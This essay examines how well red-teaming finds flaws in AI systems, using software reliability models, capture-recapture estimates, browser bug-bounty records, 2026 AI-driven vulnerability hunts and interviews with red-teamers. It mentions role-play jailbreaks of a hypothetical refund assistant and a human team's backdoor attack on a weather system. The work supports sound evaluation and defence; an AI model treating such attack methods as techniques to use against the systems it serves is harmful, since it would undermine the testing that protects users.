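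Incentives influence where people look for flaws. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, found that many more outside bug hunters reported flaws in the finished releases of two web browsers than in the development versions. The researchers suggest changing the rewards to draw more bug hunters to the development versions. An employee whose manager wants to release a model by a set date has an incentive not to look for flaws that could delay the launch.

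Few of these differences depend on who employs the tester. Someone from the shop's returns department may have less in common with its engineers than a contractor who trained with them does. This model of search is a reason to choose a second team that differs from the first, and hiring outsiders is only one way to do that.

### Why testing slows down in large systems

Large programs contain many flaws, and some are far more likely to be found than others. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) used a method from thermodynamics to work out how testing affects such programs.

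The chance that a single bug survives t random tests falls exponentially, approximately as e^(−Et) when E, the share of tests that trigger the bug, is small. Yet a 1984 study of IBM's mainframe operating systems showed that in a large system, the chance of the next test failing falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. If a system's failure rate halved with every 100 tests, 1,000 tests would cut it about a thousandfold. Under k/t, going from 100 tests to 1,000 cuts it only tenfold.

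Both patterns can hold at once because testing removes the frequent bugs first. Suppose that rare bugs outnumber common ones so that the density of bugs with trigger rate E is k/E. After t tests, a bug with that rate still contributes E × e^(−Et) to the system's failure rate on average. Adding up all the contributions gives

∫ (k/E) × E × e^(−Et) dE = k/t.

Brady and colleagues showed that, under quite general assumptions, a large system follows this pattern over a wide range of t, and the IBM data fit it reasonably well. The rarest bugs in those data each appeared about once in 5,000 years of running time and made up a third of all the bugs discovered.

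The model implies that a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. The number of bugs removed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. If going from 100 tests to 1,000 removes 20 bugs, removing the next 20 takes another 9,000 tests. The "Murphy's law" of the title is that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests.

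So far the tests have been random, but real testers concentrate on a program's expected use or on what they know. If a team spends 1,000 tests on one tenth of a uniform program, that tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had spread 10,000 tests over the whole. The team sees its failure rate drop quickly but learns almost nothing about the other nine tenths. Brady and colleagues add that a new tester who takes over such a program often finds several important bugs quite quickly. The case for a second round of red-teaming rests on this claim, but they base it on their own experience of developing software and give no counts.

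They also recommend that different testers work in parallel, because each then finds bugs more often. In the example with 20 flaws, the staff and the outsiders with reversed chances find 19.5 flaws between them whether they work in parallel or one after the other. Working in parallel takes ten weeks instead of twenty, but they find about 3.6 of the flaws twice.

The k/t law describes a program whose engineers trace each failure to its cause and repair it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, are more cautious about repairs, because there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do. They write that the conservative approach is to treat a repaired program as new and count only its failure-free running since the last fix. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one request in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 realistic requests in a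 row without a failure. For one in 10,000, it takes about 46,000. The shop would have to restart the count with build 2 and again with build 3.

The same arithmetic applies to AI benchmarks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that finding no failures on a modest benchmark can be strong evidence of safety if the harm would be frequent. Below a certain rate of harm, no fixed test set of feasible size is enough. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with this limit and found them several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

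### Programs written separately that fail together

Engineers encountered shared blind spots long before AI red-teaming began. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running every version and taking the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each failed once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million runs.

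In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Even so, systems that took the majority answer of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, according to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues.

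Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate work does not produce independent failures. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs drawn separately from that population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

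The first term is the joint failure rate if the programs failed independently. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the programmers never meet. The 2001 review gives a small invented example in which each program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but they actually fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

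Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that work by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one team and easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, a measure of how far the two teams' difficulties rise and fall together:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

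Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If team A struggles where team B does well, the two can do better than independence.

The same formula applies to red teams, with "misses a flaw" in place of "fails on an input". In the example with 20 flaws, a team that works for ten weeks misses an average flaw with probability 0.42. If two such teams missed flaws independently, both would miss 0.42² of the flaws, or 3.6 of the 20. Two teams with the staff's probabilities both miss 6.7, while the staff and their mirror image both miss 0.5. Telling two teams not to talk to each other does nothing to bring 6.7 down toward 0.5.

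*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proved the result for finding faults and illustrated it with an experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists had trained students either to check code by reading it or to test a program by running it. The students then examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds the researchers had seen at real contractors. The results came from 27 checkers and 36 testers.

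The two methods tended to miss different faults. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used such figures to calculate how many faults would remain after two rounds.

| Two rounds of work | Faults left in program 1 | Faults left in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
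| Checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| Checking once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, mixing the methods worked better than using only one, even though the testers were on average worse than the checkers. In program 2, the mixture also did better than it would have if the two groups' misses had been independent, because what was hard for one group tended to be easy for the other. Mixing still helped in program 1, where the two groups tended slightly to find the same things hard.

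This is the most direct evidence here for the argument about two teams, but it tests differences in method rather than differences between teams. All the participants were students from the same discipline, and the groups differed in the training they had just received. Nobody examined a program twice either, since the two-round figures were calculated from one round of individual results. A company could apply the lesson without hiring anyone by having half its staff read the assistant's instructions and tool code while the other half pretends to be customers.

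The proof also assumes that two rounds of either method would be equally effective. In that case, one round of each is at least as good as two rounds of either, and better if the methods' strengths differ at all. If one method is much worse, repeating the better one can be more effective than using both. Likewise, a second round by the internal team can be more effective than a round by an outside team that has a fresh perspective but little skill or only two days of access.

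### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams search the same build separately, their duplicates can help to estimate how many flaws neither team found. Suppose the staff find 40 flaws and the outsiders 30, with 12 in common. The staff have then found 12 of the outsiders' 30 flaws, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the staff have found 40% of the total, and 40 is 40% of 100. As a formula, the estimated total is

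40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so 42 remain unfound.

Statisticians call this capture-recapture. It dates to at least 1787, and ecologists later popularized it for counting animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Software engineers have used the method since 1992, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated pairs of inspectors, varying the inspectors' abilities and how hard the defects were to find. Chapman's version, which adds one to each count to correct for small samples, was the most useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again. Relying on it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting anything twice. In the example,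 it gives 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97 flaws.

The formula is simple because it relies on strong assumptions. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which applied it to two lists of deaths, names four. Being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and everyone in the population must have the same chance of being observed. The researchers must be able to match entries that refer to the same person. The population must also be closed, with nobody entering or leaving between the counts.

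Red teams almost certainly violate the condition of equal chances, because some flaws are easy for everybody to find. Suppose the estimate of 100 is correct, and add 20 flaws so obvious that both teams find all of them. The staff now have 60, the outsiders have 50, and 32 are common to both. The estimated total falls to 60 × 50 / 32, or about 94, even though the true total has risen to 120. By this estimate about 16 flaws remain unfound, when the true number is still 42.

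The original example with 20 flaws shows how wrong this estimate can be. Two teams with the staff's probabilities would each find about 11.5 flaws in ten weeks and share 9.8 of them. These averages give an estimate of 13.6 flaws in total. The teams would have found 13.3 between them, so the shop would conclude that it was nearly finished when 6.7 flaws remained. If the second team has the reversed probabilities instead, the overlap falls to 3.6 and the estimate rises to 37.5, almost twice the true total. The estimated number of remaining flaws is therefore lowest when the second team has found the fewest new ones.

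Two lists can't reveal which of these errors has occurred. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that checking for dependence between two sources takes at least a third, and recommends using three or more. The shop would have to hire another team just to find out how alike the first two were. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* reports that when students inspected real software requirements that contained their own natural mistakes, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

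### Repairs and failures without a fixed list

Repairs between rounds violate the condition of a closed population. If the engineers fix all 40 of the staff's flaws before the outsiders begin, the outsiders can find only 18 of their 30. The overlap is then zero, so the basic formula requires dividing by zero. Chapman's version gives 778, which is meaningless. Partial repairs are more misleading because the answer looks reasonable. If the engineers fix only ten of the 12 shared flaws, the outsiders find 20, of which two are shared, and the estimate rises from 100 to 400. Any new flaw that the repairs introduce adds to the error, since only the outsiders can find it. Counts of people on the street have the same problem. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, warns that children who entered or left an area during a two-day count would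 have inflated its estimates.

Freezing the build solves that problem, but it doesn't settle what counts as one flaw. In ordinary software, a vulnerability usually comes from a specific mistake, such as a badly configured access control, and two reports traced to the same mistake describe the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with AI models, which routinely fail in ways nobody predicted and for reasons that are hard to establish afterwards.

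Suppose one tester gets the refund assistant to write a poem through role-play, and another gets a cake recipe the same way. These may be two flaws or a single weakness to role-play, and the estimate of the total number of flaws depends on how they are counted. If the testers have 40 and 30 findings, a strict judge who accepts six matches between them would estimate 200 flaws, while a generous judge who accepts 20 would estimate 60 for the same assistant.

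Automated red-teaming also requires this judgement. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts "unique" vulnerabilities and scores their novelty by their distance from known examples, so somebody has to decide how to measure distance and how much of it makes a failure new. False alarms also distort the count. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that ecologists create by misreading genetic samples. A ghost inflates the total because it appears on one list and never on the other. A red team makes the same kind of error when it reports a harmless answer as a failure, or when it can't reproduce a failure it saw once.

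There may be no fixed total to estimate. Customers invent new requests, and people may later decide that a kind of answer nobody minded is harmful. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim of AI red-teaming as a view of a system's entire "harm surface" and adds that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Without knowing the size of that surface, nobody can say what share of it a team has covered.

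One possible next step is to measure how quickly new kinds of failure appear. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that within one area of use, the number of distinct kinds grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Brady and colleagues derived a similar slowdown for bugs. For language models, logarithmic growth is still a postulate. *The Architecture of Errors* describes the test still needed, which involves taking samples of increasing size from one deployment and counting the kinds of failure in each.

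Until someone does that, the overlap estimate is most useful for a narrow question. The shop could have both teams attack build 1 in the same two weeks, postpone repairs, and count only improper payments, matching them by the check that failed. If the teams had similar backgrounds and tools, the shop should treat the result as a minimum.

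## What browser bug records show about insiders and outsiders

Flaws in ordinary software are much easier to count and match than flaws in AI systems. For years, browser makers have logged who reported each security flaw, when, and which part and version of the browser it affected. If someone reports a flaw already on the list, staff mark the new report as a duplicate.

Atefi and colleagues used these logs to compare the flaws that insiders reported, the flaws that outside bug hunters reported, and the flaws that attackers exploited against users. They studied Firefox from 2012 to 2022 and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022.

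### Sorting 31,000 reports

The Chromium data contain 25,358 valid reports, 13,137 from insiders and 12,221 from outsiders. The Firefox data contain 6,066, with 4,229 from insiders and 1,837 from outsiders.

For Chromium, the researchers first sorted reports by the reporter's email address, counting Google and Chromium addresses as internal, along with ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system. Google employees sometimes filed reports that outsiders had sent them privately, so the researchers also searched the comments for phrases such as "thanks to" followed by the outsider's name. For Firefox, they started from Mozilla's own labels, then found around 650 reports that seemed to come from Mozilla staff but came from outsiders. They could tell internal from external Firefox reports in 97% of cases.

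They traced each report marked as a duplicate back to the original, sometimes through a chain of other duplicates. They excluded repeat reports by the same person and cases where Mozilla had opened a second report only to complete the first. The remaining duplicates were rediscoveries, in which different people had independently reported the same flaw.

### Different flaws, even in the same release

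The researchers compared insiders and outsiders with Pearson's chi-squared test. The test assumes at first that both groups report the same mix of flaws, so if a fifth of all reports concern one component, about a fifth of each group's reports should too. If O is the actual number of reports in a category and E the number expected under that assumption, the test adds up

(O − E)² / E

for every category and both groups. The larger the total, the less likely it is that chance explains the difference.

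In both browsers, the two groups differed significantly in the release affected, the severity, the component, the kind of weakness and the programming language. Chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in 1,000. But with thousands of reports, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the sizes of the differences also matter.

| | Chromium insiders | Chromium outsiders | Firefox insiders | Firefox outsiders |
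|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about stable releases | 50.1% | 78.9% | 45.9% | 57.8% |
| Most common weakness | Memory buffer error | Expired pointer | Memory buffer error | Memory buffer error |
| Most affected component | Page display (Blink) | Page display (Blink) | JavaScript compiler | Page structure and HTML |

A memory buffer error lets a program read or write outside the block of memory set aside for a task. An expired pointer leads a program to use memory it has already given up. A stable release is the version ordinary people use, while development releases are used mostly by testers and bug hunters.

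The gap in releases is large, and it raises the same problem as the developers' records. Outsiders might report different flaws only because they more often look at software after its launch. Atefi and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on stable releases alone, and the groups still differed significantly in severity, component, weakness and language. One contrast in the table disappeared, as memory buffer errors were the most common weakness for both groups in Chromium's stable releases. In Firefox's stable releases, insiders still reported flaws most often in the JavaScript engine, and outsiders in page structure and HTML.

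This is good evidence that outsiders complemented the internal teams, and it is based on far more cases than anything in the AI companies' system cards. With more time, the internal teams might have found some of the flaws that outsiders found, but this evidence does not show how many.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that two or more people reported independently. It tends to rise when more people search and when flaws stay open longer.

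| | Chromium stable | Chromium development | Firefox stable | Firefox development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Flaws in Chromium's stable releases seem to have been harder to find than those in its development releases. They were twice as likely to be rediscovered, but stable releases had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters, and their flaws stayed open about 6.5 times as long. If the flaws were equally easy to find, one would expect that much more searching to more than double rediscoveries. Firefox's stable releases had a lower rediscovery rate than its development releases despite having more reporters, though faster fixes explain some of the difference.

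Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in development releases are easier to find, and that testing before release removes many of the easy ones. Among flaws that nobody had yet fixed, the chance of rediscovery was highest in the first days after the first report, then fell quickly but with a long tail. This pattern fits a small pool of easy flaws and a larger number that can stay hidden for years, like the easy and hard flaws in the search model.

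A rate of about 9% is probably a low estimate of how often a second searcher would succeed, so it does not mean that a second team would miss 91% of what the first team found. Flaws are often fixed within weeks, which ends the search for them. Duplicates usually earn no reward, so some hunters may not file them, and employees who can see an open report have little reason to file another. The rates also count finds by any two people, including two outsiders, so they do not measure the overlap between an internal and an external team.

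Rediscovery is common enough, at 4% to 12% even with the undercounting, to make ignoring a known flaw risky. Some researchers have argued that proactive fixes do little good, because attackers might never have found the flaws and a fix can reveal them. That argument works only if rediscovery is very rare.

### Outsiders are not the same as attackers

A company that hires outsiders often wants to know what an attacker would find. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. They started from a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and searched the bug reports for phrases such as "exploited in the wild".

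The exploited flaws differed significantly from those outsiders reported, both in the releases they affected and in their severity. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of the outsiders' reports. For Firefox, the figures were 88.9% and about 58%. Google had rated 71.4% of the exploited Chromium flaws as high severity, compared with 45.3% of those outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of those outsiders reported.

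The difference in releases is unsurprising, since an attacker gains little from breaking a version that few people use. Some of the difference in severity may be circular, because Mozilla now reserves its "critical" rating for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to have used. It probably used a broader definition early in the study, when it rated hundreds of flaws a year critical. By 2021 that number had fallen to zero.

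There is a hint in Firefox that attackers exploit kinds of mistake that outsiders rarely notice, which would be more worrying. Attackers most often exploited XPConnect, the code that links JavaScript to the browser's internals, and outsiders seldom reported flaws there. But there were too few exploited cases to test for differences in component or weakness. Memory buffer errors, the most common exploited weakness in both browsers, were also very common in outsiders' reports. The sample also leaves out undetected attacks.

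Outside testers are therefore an imperfect stand-in for attackers, mainly because they divide their effort differently. If the online shop pays its contractors for each finding, they may spend a week collecting twenty ways to make the refund assistant rude, while a thief would spend that week attacking the payment tool.

### Bug hunters run out of finds and move on

Outsiders also find bugs more slowly as a programme ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other organisations, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). The rate of new discoveries fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since a programme's launch, so the rate dropped to about 40% of its earlier level by the time a programme was ten times as old.

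Individual researchers' chance of another find fell much more steeply, roughly as k^(−1.85), where k is the number of finds. On that curve, the chance at the second find is 28% of the chance at the first, and at the fourth it is 8%. New people with different skills keep arriving, so a programme can keep yielding bugs even as each participant finds fewer, although new code may help too.

Maillart and colleagues also found that new programmes draw reports away from old ones. Bug hunters have good reason to switch, since a new programme still has easy flaws to find. When an old programme has a quiet month, the software may therefore have become safer, or the best hunters may have left for another company's launch.

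The steep decline for individuals supports bringing in new testers, from inside or outside, instead of keeping the same ones for longer.

### What carries over to AI

In one way, the browser records are a better test of the two-team idea than the AI companies' records. Chromium and Firefox are open source, so outsiders can read the same code as employees, whereas the external firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra had less access than OpenAI's own team. Unequal access is therefore less likely to explain why browser insiders and outsiders find different flaws.

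Automation is a bigger problem for the comparison. The Chromium data include ClusterFuzz among the insiders, but ClusterFuzz is an automated tool for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Some of the difference between employees and outsiders may therefore be a difference between machines and people. An AI company that replays thousands of jailbreaks automatically and hires people to improvise would see a similar difference.

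Bounties also influence where outsiders look. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* discourage people from hunting in the newest experimental builds, because staff usually find and fix those bugs quickly. Atefi and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that companies should pay outsiders to look more at development releases. The average fix time of 12 days supports Google's approach for flaws that would have been found anyway, but the researchers' suggestion makes sense for easy flaws that survive into the stable release.

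Mozilla also uses rewards to steer what outsiders look for. According to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Firefox's top reward for escaping the browser's sandbox now goes only to attacks that take over its main, unsandboxed process. Bug hunters who choose targets by reward will report more of those attacks, even if their skills haven't changed.

Counting failures is the hardest part of the browser method to transfer to AI systems. Mozilla can rate a flaw as serious from the way the browser crashes, without building a working attack. A chatbot's harmful answer produces no crash, so the count of failures depends on the judge. The browser records support the general claim that insiders and outsiders can complement each other, but it would be a mistake to apply the 9% rediscovery rate to a chatbot.

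### Who finds browser flaws now that AI is searching

The data end in 2022, and AI has since changed how bugs are found. In early 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), working with Mozilla, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

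Mozilla then built its own system, in which AI models look for a flaw in a given file and write a test to prove it is real. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the 423 security bugs the organisation fixed in April 2026. The figures marked "about" come from its statement that 111 of the bugs split roughly into thirds.

| How the bug came to light | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
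|---|---|
| Mozilla's system with Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| The same system and model, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other models | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

Outsiders accounted for less than 10% of these fixes, compared with 30% of the Firefox reports in the older data. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the older one includes duplicates. But outsiders hadn't become less productive. In April, Mozilla fixed 41 security bugs found by outsiders, more than the 20 to 30 it usually fixed in a month from all sources in 2025.

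The other 382 are also hard to call purely internal. Mozilla's staff ran the search, but another company had built the main model, and Mozilla developed its system after receiving a first batch of bugs from Anthropic's team. An outside team's most valuable contribution may sometimes be a method that insiders can use.

That method found flaws that both groups had long missed, including one that was 20 years old and another in code that internal and external researchers had already fuzzed extensively. This may be partly because AI searches differently. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source software, traced 51.5% of the bugs that AI discovered to reading source code, compared with 5.6% of bugs reported without AI. About two-thirds of the reports without AI came from ordinary use of the software. As in the railway signalling experiment, people who run a program notice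 different things from people who read its code, and AI now does much of the reading.

Earlier reports from outsiders still helped protect Firefox when the AI tested it in 2026. Outsiders had found several ways of escaping the browser's sandbox by tampering with the templates that JavaScript objects share, and Mozilla had responded by locking the templates. Its staff watched the AI try the same method many times and fail.

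Google saw a similar surge. Its two most recent major Chrome versions fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). By March 2026 the company had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. It changed its bug bounty to favour reports that add to what its own staff find. SecurityWeek reported that individual payouts might fall. But in October Google quadrupled its base rewards for memory-safety flaws, according to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026). This suggests Google still wants outsiders' help with the harder bugs.

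Outsiders can still find serious flaws after these internal sweeps. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security firm XBOW took six days to combine three Chrome bugs into an attack that could run code on Windows, using a public OpenAI model. In November, months after Mozilla's own AI search, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported another large batch of Firefox flaws. A newer model or newly written code could explain that batch just as well as the different team.

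### More duplicates, but the same hard flaws

If outsiders all search with the same AI tools, they may start finding the same flaws. This has already happened with Linux, the open-source operating system. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau wrote that Linux's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He said most reports were now correct, but duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to new Linux documentation, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day.

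The rediscovery rates from 2008 to 2022 are therefore probably too low for flaws that AI can find easily. Such flaws are also more urgent to fix, because an attacker can run the same tools. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Torvalds regards such bugs as "pretty much by definition not secret".

Other flaws remain hard to find, even for AI. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could rediscover 95 known vulnerabilities in specific versions of real software. The models were told which files to examine but not what was wrong with them. When they had four attempts at each vulnerability and some background on the code, 21 vulnerabilities were found by all ten models and 11 were found by none. Nine of those 11 were in C programs.

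The experiment also comes close to the comparison that AI companies have avoided, between adding a second team and having the first do more work. Four attempts by the best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities. One attempt by each of the four best models found only three more on average, 68, even though the other three models were weaker on their own. Repetition made a bigger difference than mixing models, since each model found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities in four attempts than in one.

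Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, a company whose AI originally discovered all 95 vulnerabilities, so the sample favours flaws that AI can find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used only six bugs, all linked to Claude Mythos, and the results were much worse. GPT-5.5 found the right bug in five of 18 attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in one of 18. Two red teams that rely on similar models could therefore share many findings and still miss the same hard flaws.

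## What red-teamers say about their work

Browser bug records show that insiders and outsiders report different flaws, but not why. Testers can give reasons in interviews. For example, a manager may have told them to stop, or they may have had only three days with the system. But they don't know how many failures each side found or missed.

For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Eight were employees who attacked their own organisation's systems, and three of these were engineers with other duties. The rest were a product manager, two testers at outsourcing firms, an outside expert on risk management and five university researchers.

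More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and the researchers found some of them through earlier participants, so several may know each other. Interviews with so few people can identify kinds of problems but not measure how common they are. China's rules on banned content also shape some of the work, so not every finding will apply elsewhere.

### Testing a system that is already finished

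Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem means redoing finished work. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

The other outsourced tester had worked on weather prediction software. The team got in through a backdoor, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated false reports of weather disasters. The fakes were entertaining, and the leaders at first thought they could use them for social media promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

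Both stories come from contractors, who have a client to please as well as a boss, although people usually worry that employees will give in to this kind of pressure. Employees felt the pressure too. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

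Red teams were also small and junior. One government project had six junior red-teamers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Senior engineers may not want to hear from a junior red-teamer that their design has a fundamental flaw. A company's count of problems found and fixed could therefore leave out some of the most serious ones.

The work can also lead testers to leave. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, although some testers spent their days labelling violent or pornographic output. At one company, men who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or quit, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to leave. When testers leave, the team loses what they had learned about the system's weaknesses.

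Some organisations set low goals from the start. An employee of an online shopping platform said the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The outside risk expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An outsider working from such a list will probably find much the same failures as an employee would.

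### How insiders and outsiders search

One of the university researchers thought that company red-teamers know too much about how their colleagues trained the model, so they look for flaws along the same lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". For example, if the shop's staff know that the engineers spent a month on the date check, they may spend just as long attacking it.

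This account of how shared assumptions arise is plausible, but it is an outsider's opinion of insiders, and the study did not compare the two groups' findings. The tests of GPT-6 Astra are evidence against it, because OpenAI's own staff did better than the outside firms.

The risk expert's manager told the team to use their imaginations rather than repeat familiar attacks, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. This encourages new ideas, but it means nobody checks whether the engineers fixed the old problems. OpenAI's team tried both old and new attacks on Astra, which seems wiser.

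Interviews with 25 people who look for security flaws in ordinary software suggest that experience matters more than method. Company testers and independent hackers followed similar steps. They learned how a program worked, looked for places to attack it, tried inputs and judged whether the result was a security flaw. Their findings differed largely because their experience had taught them different things about security.

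The hackers had learned from many programs, through bug bounties, hacking competitions and other people's reports, whereas the testers had learned mostly at work, on their own company's products. The testers knew how the software was supposed to behave and could ask the developers about it, while the hackers had to work this out from outside and then persuade strangers that a flaw was real. If experience is the main difference, a company could get some of the benefit of outsiders by sending its testers to hacking competitions. But the samples were small, and the interviews took place before chatbots became common.

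### The users whom testers rarely meet

*Organization Matters* states in its abstract that subtle risks to vulnerable users remain invisible until after launch. The interviews support this only indirectly. Few red-teamers drew on research with users, and they gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. One named teenagers, another named people who are easily misled, and a third named only the company's own customers. Testers who don't know these groups will probably miss some of what harms them, but the paper doesn't document a specific case in which a red team missed a harm that a user later suffered.

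Outside experts don't always have the knowledge a team lacks. One company asked psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. They understood distress but didn't know how people would react to an AI that asked about it. They recommended standard questionnaires that worked well in clinics but left people confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them. The company shortened the questionnaires because its users were impatient.

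Other teams found ways to learn about such problems without relying on users to encounter them after launch. One of the outsourced testers described a user survey about AI weather and disaster alerts, which found that older people who received a single false alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A product manager at an education company had his team look for content that was "not good" for schoolchildren, such as misleading answers, even when nobody would call it harmful.

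Public events bring in some of the missing people, but usually late. Singh and colleagues observe that these events let the public judge only systems that companies have already built. A pensioner at such an event can report that an alert is frightening, but has had no say in whether the company should use AI to send alerts.

### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers of the most advanced models complain mainly about time and access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews published accounts of tests for abilities that could cause serious harm. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, but the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

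The difference in useful time may be greater than the difference in test length. Suppose a security firm needs three working days to connect its tools to the shop's assistant and learn how it behaves. A one-week test then leaves two days for attacks, while a test of 20 working days leaves 17, more than eight times as many.

Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. They can still run public benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses. A short test therefore favours known attack strings, which are ready on the first day, over attacks that testers build for one system. But longer access can delay a launch, and the developer may change the model so much in 20 days that the results no longer describe the version it releases.

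Many outside testers have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the outputs but can't inspect the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues want developers to share more, including the methods and results of their own tests, because outsiders could then spot what insiders overlooked. A developer could wait until halfway through the outside testing to share its internal results, so that the insiders' assumptions don't shape the whole search.

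By July 2026, some testers had days for testing instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Good tests were also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a customer wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

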